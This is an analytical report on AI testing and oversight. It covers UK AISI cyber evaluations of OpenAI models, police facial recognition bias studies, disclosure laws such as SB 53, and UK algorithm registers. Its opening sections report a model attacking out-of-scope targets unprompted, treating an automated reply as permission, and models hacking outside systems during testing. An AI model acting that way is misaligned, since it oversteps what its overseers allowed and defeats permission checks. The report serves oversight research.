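If AISI ran each of the first two models 48 times, which would fit both percentages, Astra completed 14 attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol completed three. The 95% Wilson intervals would then be about 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%. The difference between the two models would be hard to attribute to chance, but either measured rate could be far from the true one. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but that doesn't establish that its true rate is zero. Twenty runs without a completed attack, for example, would be compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate.

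To check whether Astra had misunderstood its instructions, AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Unclear wording may therefore have contributed to some of the attacks, but it cannot explain all of them.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A company can't rely on its agents' requests for permission to prevent dangerous actions if the agents can take an automated reply as approval.

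AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra may have detected signs that its surroundings were not real, which could have raised or lowered the rate. The scenarios also drew on earlier incidents, and most customers will never put the model in a similar position. The 29.2% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use.

In these simulations, Astra sometimes carried out such an attack without being asked, and did so more often than its predecessors. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, but the test was not designed to show whether they do.

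OpenAI's own test with a planted off-limits target had ranked the two models the other way. GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the target, and Astra never did. A customer who saw only that result would have thought Astra was safer. The two tests differ in too many ways to say which is closer to real use, but together they show that a clean record in one scenario does not guarantee a clean record in another. This is a good reason to have a second tester that designs its own scenarios.

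However, the second opinion reached the public late. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its report 25 days later, on 28 September. OpenAI may have learned the results earlier, but customers who relied on AISI's report had to wait for publication.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. It then built a series of harder networks and spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

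The main change was that AISI did not plant an attack path in the network. When a test has a planted solution, a model might do well by recognising the type of problem. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether models could discover an attack path through a network that was not supposed to have one. AISI gave the models the objective of gaining administrative control of the part of the network that held the research, and no further guidance.

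AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed runs | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
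| Median cost of a success | $168 | $429 | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took almost three times as long.

For a success rate of 12 out of 12, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 74% to 100%, so the main doubts about the result come from the conditions of the test rather than from chance.

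AISI had meant the models to begin outside the company's defences, but a network configuration error let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, said the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". The result is still useful, because attackers do get inside real networks, for instance by tricking an employee, and security teams often test what would happen next. But it doesn't show whether the models could have completed the first stage of the attack, so Engadget's statement that the model "broke in" overstates what it did.

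The network also had no human defenders. Automated software protected individual machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems had only the security updates available before September 2026. The median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team many chances to notice it, but nobody knows how many attacks such a team would have stopped.

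AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections against high-risk hacking requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The result therefore does not show that an ordinary customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra this way.

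Other conditions made the task harder than real life, or at least different. AISI ran the tests with the internet off after finding in the summer that models in its own tests had acted against outside systems, an incident covered in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The simulated network was also small and lacked the neglected old machines that many companies still run. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that it might be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But most organisations use cloud services for logins and security, which Zero Energy did not have.

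Taking these conditions together, the result bears on the main claims as follows:

| Claim | What the result supports |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network from inside, without login details | Supported, under the conditions of the test |
| It can find a route that nobody planted | Supported, though the configuration error shortened the route |
| It is better at this work than GPT-5.6 Sol | Supported, if Sol had the same head start |
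| It can get in from outside | Not supported, because the models could skip that stage |
| It can evade a security team | Not tested |
| A customer could do this with the public version | Not tested |
| It could not do anything harder | Not supported, because a success sets only a lower bound |

AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it has reported. Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the result. The test also cannot show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra, since both succeeded every time. The newer model was faster and cheaper, but testing whether it can also do things the older one cannot would require a harder network.

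Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of UK companies' networks on their own, though he said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also said that open-weight models were about four to six months behind, so openly available models would probably gain similar abilities during 2027. People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a test with safeguards off is a reasonable guide to what they will be able to do.

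AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version and to use two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. These changes would let it measure separately how well a model gets in and what the model can do afterwards.

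### Rules for testing what public services use

None of this would help the benefits department find out whether its assistant treats applicants fairly. That requires testing the whole system on the kinds of applications it will receive, with caseworkers using it as they normally would.

The US government requires something like this from its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run, issued the current rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. An AI use is "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a person reviews the output, so having a caseworker approve each output would not by itself exempt an agency from the rules.

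For a high-impact use, an agency must do the following:

1. Test the system before deployment, in conditions that reflect its expected use, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects, and have someone review it independently.
3. Monitor the system after deployment.
4. Train the staff who use it and keep suitable human oversight.
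5. Give people affected by its decisions a way to seek human review or appeal, where appropriate.

Agencies that cannot see a supplier's code or training data must still test the system, for instance by sending it inputs and checking the outputs. Agencies had until April 2026 to make their existing uses comply, and the memorandum requires them to stop any high-impact use that does not.

These rules require the agency deploying an AI system to test it, but they leave most of the judgement to that agency. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if following it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and small pilot projects can be exempt. The rules apply only to federal agencies, although states and cities make many decisions about benefits and policing.

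In *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, Edwards (2026) reports that CAISI, which tests unreleased models, has also joined with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems. A shared method would help agencies that lack their own specialists. Each agency would still need test cases from its own work, because a method for measuring errors does not show which errors matter to, for example, benefits applicants.

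Singapore has tried to develop such methods through voluntary pilots. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which the country's media and technology regulator set up, ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. Most of the 17 were private businesses, but some were in public healthcare. The pairs tested working applications, such as tools that summarise medical records and chatbots that answer customers' questions, rather than the general models they were built on.

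In the pilot, choosing what to test was often harder than running the tests. A team had to decide which failures would matter in its own setting, and ready-made test data rarely matched that setting. Testers sometimes had to check intermediate steps, such as which document a chatbot had retrieved, because the final answer did not show where an error began. The benefits department therefore needs to trace wrong flags as well as count them. If the assistant misread a payslip before it flagged an applicant, testers need to see the misreading to know what to fix.

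The participants volunteered, and the organisations using the applications decided how to respond to the results. The pilot provides good evidence about how to test, but little evidence about whether an organisation would withdraw a useful system after a bad result.

### Police facial recognition

The UK's tests of police facial recognition show what can happen after a bad result. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, tested two kinds of system. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition compares a picture from an investigation, such as a still from a shop's security camera, with a large collection of police photographs.

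Both kinds give each pair of faces a similarity score and report a possible match if the score exceeds the match threshold. This threshold is a number that the police can adjust, unlike the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for, but also produces more false matches. The same software can therefore have very different error rates in two police forces, or in one force before and after it changes the threshold.

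In its 2023 study of live facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) found that at a match threshold of 0.6 the system recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. It wrongly matched about one in 6,000 passers-by when the watchlist had 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000.

The NPL found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at a setting of 0.6. At lower settings, Black people were significantly more likely than others to be matched wrongly. There were no false matches at 0.64. That is a good result for accuracy, but a test with no errors cannot show whether the errors that occur in wider use fall equally on different groups.

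The Metropolitan Police has since used a threshold of 0.64. In its report on the year to September 2025, it recorded ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned, a rate of about one in 300,000. Eight of the ten people were Black. How strongly this suggests bias depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned and of the watchlists. If 40% of the people scanned were Black and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about 1.2% of the time. Ten cases are too few to measure the difference between groups well or to show that there is none.

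The tests of retrospective facial recognition produced much larger differences. The system searched photographs in the Police National Database, which police forces across the UK share. The NPL measured the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not in the database that nevertheless return at least one possible match. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing in England and Wales, published the findings in December 2025. At one of the lower settings tested, the rates were:

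| Person in the search picture | False positive identification rate | Searches with a false match, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

The false match rate for Black people was more than 130 times the rate for white people. If the test included about as many Black men as Black women, women accounted for about 96% of the false matches among Black people. Results reported only by ethnicity, or only by sex, would not have shown how badly the system performed for Black women.

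A false match presents an innocent person to an investigator as a possible suspect. It does not automatically lead to an arrest, because a member of staff should compare the pictures before anyone acts on the result. But reviewers may find mistakes harder to spot when the software has selected the most similar faces from millions of photographs.

Police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024, when they received the NPL's findings. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported this in December 2025, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's police forces. The council had responded to the findings by raising the match threshold to a level at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

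At the higher setting, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The forces treated this as a loss of useful leads, and some of it surely was. But the figures count possible matches, not correct ones, so they do not measure how many guilty people the police would have missed. Judging the trade-off would require knowing how many of the extra matches at the lower setting were correct, and how many innocent people of each group investigators had to consider to find them.

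The Home Office and the council would not tell the Guardian which setting was in use at the time of its report. Without knowing the setting, outsiders could not tell which of the error rates in the NPL's results applied. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and that it would try it out in 2026. That test result covers the settings that the NPL tested, so it would remain relevant only if police forces kept to them.

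### Independence, realism and the power to stop

Neither AISI nor CAISI is wholly independent. AISI doesn't sell models and has no launch date to protect, but it depends on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes its reports can offer less. It is also part of the department that promotes AI adoption across the British economy. CAISI is exposed to politics in another way. Tom's Hardware reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was pushed out as its head after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

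When public services use a system, the state has the main conflict of interest. The NPL was independent of the companies that made the software, and its figures were damaging enough that nobody could reasonably accuse it of covering up for the police. But the Home Office, which was responsible for the service being tested, paid for the tests and published them. A US agency that tests its own system has an even closer interest in the result.

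Tests of deployed systems are more realistic. The NPL could run the same software that police forces used and measure the errors that affected people, while AISI has to build a substitute for an event it hopes will never happen. But realism also depends on the settings. An accurate test of facial recognition at a setting of 0.6 is little evidence of how it performs for a force that uses 0.56, just as a test of Astra with its classifiers off is little evidence of how well those classifiers work.

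The power to stop a system usually belongs to someone other than the tester. AISI and CAISI can warn a developer, but the Belfer Center's study suggests that the public seldom sees a documented response. The NPL could report bias, but police leaders chose the threshold and reversed their own correction within a month. In US federal agencies, the official who can order a system stopped can also waive the rule that would stop it. The European Commission is an exception because it can evaluate a model and remove it from the market, though it would have to show that the law justified the removal.

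A public body, unlike a model-testing laboratory, can decline to buy a system. The benefits department has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can insist on a trial with its own past applications, publish the settings it intends to use, and reserve the right to repeat the test and leave without penalty if the supplier changes the model. Once caseworkers depend on the assistant, the department will face the same complaint about lost productivity that led the police to lower their threshold.

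## Reports that developers publish

The benefits department can insist on a trial of its own assistant, but it can't repeat the developer's tests of the underlying model for skill at hacking or weapons design. For the results of those tests, it depends mostly on what the developer publishes, mainly in system cards, safety frameworks and transparency reports.

### What each document contains

A developer issues a system card with a specific model. The card usually describes the model, gives results from capability and propensity evaluations, states which thresholds the model has reached and explains the safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes the forecast based on replayed coding tasks. A safety framework, by contrast, covers all of the developer's models and contains its threshold rules.

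A transparency report contains what a law requires the developer to publish about a new model, which can be very little. California's SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish its web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that includes all this counts as the report, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

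A "catastrophic" risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that wrongly flagged thousands of benefit applicants would fall far below that threshold, so a transparency report is unlikely to cover the errors the department cares about most.

The developer controls almost every stage of producing the report. Its staff choose the tests, run most of them and write up the results. Internal reviewers, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, may see the results first. Outside evaluators sometimes contribute under conditions the developer sets, as Apollo and METR did with OpenAI's models. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the report no later than the model's release, so a customer may have no time to read it before the model goes on sale.

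Companies do not have to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested, so anyone who read only the reports on released models would have missed an important part of the risk.

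### What publication proves

A published card proves what the developer said and when. The statements may be wrong, but other people can now test them, quote them in a contract or use them in court.

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer that breaks these rules, fails to publish a required document or departs from its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest of these companies. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so the benefits department could not.

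The date matters because companies revise their frameworks. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so for up to a month outsiders may be reading rules that the company no longer uses. Developers may also redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can later compare the redacted text with the full one, but an ordinary reader has to rely on the developer's description of what was removed.

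### Missing tests, missing methods and missing reports

A developer can mislead readers by publishing accurate results and leaving others out. Suppose a deceptive model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent tests for deception. The model will fail eight of the tests on average, but a developer that runs all ten and reports only the passes will have at least one to report 89% of the time. The developer may have an honest reason for excluding some tests, since tests are often faulty, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Readers therefore need a list of every test the developer ran, with reasons for any it excluded.

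Leaving out the method can do as much damage. AISI could have set a low token budget, omitted it from the report, and truthfully said that Mythos Preview never took over the simulated network.

Developers sometimes publish the report late or not at all. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

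SB 53 now sets a deadline for publishing reports on the models it covers. It also requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but a large developer's own framework describes how the company decides whether a change is substantial enough. A buyer who sees no new report cannot tell whether the model is essentially the same or the developer counts only very large changes as substantial.

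### How much context the reports give

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, produced by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025. It scored how fully each report covered six kinds of context, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none.

| Context | What readers need to know | Average score | Reports that scored 0 |
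|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 | 8 of 20 |
| Scope | What they tested, and for what purpose | 1.25 | None |
| Methodology | How they ran the tests and interpreted scores | 1.15 | None |
| Access and resources | Their access to the model, time, computing and funding | 0.35 | 13 of 20 |
| Process integrity | Who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 | 17 of 20 |
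| Review | Independent checks, and a way to correct errors | 1.10 | 2 of 20 |

Every report gave some information about what the testers did, but most gave none about the conditions the testers worked under. Even the three that scored above zero for process integrity mostly described contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores, rather than with the evaluators. The review score is also generous, because it gives credit for contact details and clear definitions, among other things. Only four reports stated whether they had gone through peer review or a quality check before publication.

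None of the 20 included criteria for when its findings would become obsolete, such as after further training. This would be a serious gap for the benefits department, whose supplier may update the model several times during a contract.

The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A developer could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed its report and explaining why. Scores also varied widely between reports from the same company, with the averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. The most recent report in the study dates from February 2025, so the study does not measure how complete the system cards of 2026 are.

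Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents. Only two required or recommended that evaluators disclose their access and resources, and eight did so for process integrity, so most developers that left this information out broke no rule. SB 53 requires large developers to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but not who paid them or how long they had.

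The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about testing and other matters, such as training data, computing and what happens after release. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Because the index measures openness, a high score does not show that a company's model is safe. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training computation, and how people used their models and with what effects.

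### Who must publish what, and from when

| | When duties begin | Main disclosures | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework and transparency reports | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Framework and transparency reports | State review of frameworks, but no required audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 for some duties; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits | Framework and transparency reports | Annual independent audit |
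| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Framework and model report to the AI Office; public summaries where needed | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

In New York, a new state office will oversee large developers and review their frameworks with the help of the research centre at Binghamton. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

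Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Lawyers' summaries differ slightly on when its duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the framework and audit duties at the start of 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed, gives the same date for transparency reporting as well.

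The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the regulator may know much more than the public. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

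*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why California started with disclosure. Regulators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy: companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and government bodies check what they claim. (Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.)

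So far California mostly trusts developers to follow their own frameworks. Akerman, a law firm, finds no clear mechanism in California or New York for checking whether they do. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but these regulate who may audit and don't require anyone to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists some of the independence rules. For example, an auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign someone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company within the past 12 months.

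### What an auditor can check

In Illinois, auditors will check whether developers follow the protocols they wrote for themselves. How much this achieves depends on the wording. Consider three promises that a company might make:

- "We will test each model at least every four months." The auditor can compare the dates of the tests and find a breach.
- "We will use appropriate elicitation." The auditor can confirm that testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, but almost any effort might count as appropriate.
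- "We will stop if the model can take over a well-defended bank without help." The auditor can confirm that the company ran the agreed test and that the model failed it. If a much weaker model would already be dangerous, the company still passes.

An auditor also cannot apply a standard that does not exist, such as the Critical safeguards standard missing from OpenAI's framework.

Akerman compares SB 315 to US securities law, which makes companies disclose information but leaves investors to judge whether the shares are worth buying. The comparison makes SB 315 look slightly better than it is, because financial auditors check accounts against standards that the company did not write. California may move toward outside standards of this kind. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training,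 development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to pass these proposals.

Another weakness is that evaluators can depend on developers for payment and access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both California auditor laws, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports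 that Newsom's experts suggested the state consider assigning auditors to companies.

Either change would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor, without fixing a weak framework. Compulsory audits may also encourage companies to do only what the law requires. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

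### Liability and vagueness

Supporters of disclosure argue that if a company has to put its safety practices in writing, it can be compared with its rivals and taken to court if it misleads people. California is now testing the legal part of this argument. On 16 November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging among other things that the company's safety promises were deceptive.

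California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

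Investigators could compare the published count with what the company told them, but the larger number emerged only through an investigation. The state is also suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53's incident-reporting duty may not have covered the attack, because loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that in September, Newsom ordered experts to consider extending the definition to incidents like this one.

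Critics can reply that liability gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises to test every four months can be fined for being a week late, while one that promises to test "regularly" could go a year without testing before anyone could show a breach. Likewise, outsiders can disprove "our filters block 99% of harmful requests" but not "our filters are robust". Legal advisers will tend to prefer the vaguer wording, which is less useful to customers.

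SB 53 limits this a little, because it bans misleading statements as well as false ones. Asking every company the same precise questions would do more, since a vague answer would then stand out, as it does in the Transparency Index. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework describing their "approach" to ten topics, from thresholds to the security of model weights. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California has to make early. The law penalises a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", but a court may have to decide whether one sentence on each topic is enough.

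## Public registers of algorithms

Public registers of the systems that government bodies use are meant to provide information missing from developers' system cards, such as whether a claimant's benefits office uses a particular model.

The UK government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes it as one of the responses to scandals such as the one over the 2020 algorithm that estimated British school exam grades and unfairly favoured private school pupils. In February 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for its own departments.

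### Which tools need a record

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a department to publish a record for any tool that has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect, or that interacts directly with the public. A tool that only scores or sorts cases can count as having significant influence, even if a person makes every decision. A process has public effect if, for instance, it affects someone's rights, finances or eligibility for a programme.

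Whether a tool needs a record depends more on how it is used than on the technology. Software that converts handwriting to text needs no record if a department uses it in an archive, but it does if the department uses it on application forms, because applicants might lose out if it misreads their writing. Likewise, a civil servant can use Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting without a record, but a tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation needs one.

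Statistical models that inform general policy are usually out of scope, as are tools that have not yet reached a pilot. The mandate covers central departments and any of their agencies that deal with the public. The standard is only a recommendation for councils and police forces, so a police force can use live facial recognition without publishing a record. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act are also exempt.

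The invented benefits department would have to publish a record for its assistant, because a flag affects how the department handles someone's application.

### From draft to publication

The government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A named contact in the department identifies the tools in scope. For each tool, a lead collects information from the staff who use it, the data scientists and any supplier.
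2. The lead fills in the fields. Tier 1 is a short description for the general public. Tier 2 is for readers such as journalists and campaigners, and covers the owner, the supplier, the tool's role in decisions, human review, appeals, the model, its data and the risks.
3. The department takes out anything exempt, and its lawyers, press office and senior managers may need to approve the rest.
4. A central team reviews the record and publishes it on GOV.UK.
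5. The department should check the record every few months and mark it "Retired" once the tool is out of use.

Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. The central team checks that the language is clear and that the department has completed every applicable field. The guidance describes this review as "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself", so a record on GOV.UK is still the department's own account of the tool.

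Exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. The department treats the full record as if someone had requested it under the Act, and removes anything it would be entitled to withhold. Under the policy, a vague description is preferable to an empty field. If the department could not confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing.

Someone who is refused information under the Act can complain to the Information Commissioner. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, points out in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) that there is no equivalent route for the register. She sees a risk that departments are "marking their own homework".

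The mandate is a policy, not a law, and the government enforces it mainly through its control of spending. In February 2026 a minister stated, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool in scope. The official guidance on spending requests, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is less strict. It requires teams to explain how they will comply only if officials have rated the request as high-risk or put it under closer control, and answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection. A cheap tool could therefore avoid the check.

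### One record, read closely

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. On 16 December 2025 DWP published a record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, for the model that screens these requests for fraud. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and requests it rates as high-risk go to an employee.

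| A claimant's question | What she can learn from the record |
|---|---|
| Does the department use a model on requests like mine? | Yes, before it pays an advance |
| Can the model refuse me? | No, an employee reviews each flagged request and decides |
| Does the employee know that the model flagged me? | No, flagged requests arrive mixed with a control group |
| Will a flag delay my money? | By a median of one day, if the employee approves the request |
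| Can I appeal? | Yes, in the same way as for any payment decision |
| Which facts about me does it use? | "Claim characteristics", with no list |
| How many requests does it screen? | Withheld |
| Which version is in use? | Withheld |
| How often is a flag wrong? | Not given |
| Did it flag me? | Outside the scope of a register |

Hiding the source of a referral from employees is a sensible safeguard, because an employee who knows that software flagged a claimant as suspicious may look harder for a reason to refuse. But it also means the employee who turns down a request can't tell the claimant whether the model flagged her.

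The department withheld 17 fields under the Act's exemption for the prevention and detection of crime. The exemption is plausible for some of them, since a fraudster who knew which data the model used might avoid a flag. It is harder to see how anyone could exploit the version number of a model that only the department can run. Without the version number, readers can't tell whether a published test applies to the model now in use.

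Some of the completed fields are not very informative either. The department states that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group, but it doesn't give either rate. If reviewers reject 1% of the control group, they reject about 3% of the flagged requests and approve the other 97%; if they reject 20% of the control group, they reject about 60% of the flagged requests. The department estimates that fraud and error accounted for at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If a similar share of requests in the control group involved fraud or error, roughly 22% of flagged requests would too, and more than three-quarters of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. This is only a rough guide, because it treats a share of money as a share of people.

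Two statements about human involvement are also hard to reconcile. The department writes in the appeals field that a human makes all payment decisions, but in the performance field it compares flagged requests with those "approved automatically". Presumably a person decides every flagged case and some other requests are approved without a person's involvement, but readers have to infer this.

The department lists no risks in the field for risks and mitigations. It writes that there are "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it is reasonable to keep using the model. This repeats the summary of an assessment it had published in July, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2025). But the department omits the summary's next point, that it would retrain the model because of inconsistencies in the results.

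In Trendall's account of those inconsistencies, the model was more likely to flag people who were not UK nationals and people aged 35 and over. Reviewers rejected flagged requests from non-UK nationals at the same rate as those from UK nationals, but flagged requests from people aged 35 and over were less likely to deserve rejection. The result for age is stronger evidence of a fault, because it means that older claimants faced more mistaken flags. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department had been able to test fully, so "minimal concerns" partly reflects a lack of data on characteristics such as race.

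The record also does not show how much money the model saves. There, the department credits the model with contributing to a fall of more than half in the estimated scale of the fraud. In a letter to MPs, the department's top official put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests, and attributed much larger savings to the department's controls as a whole. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the record would probably overestimate the model's share.

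### What the benefits department would need to publish

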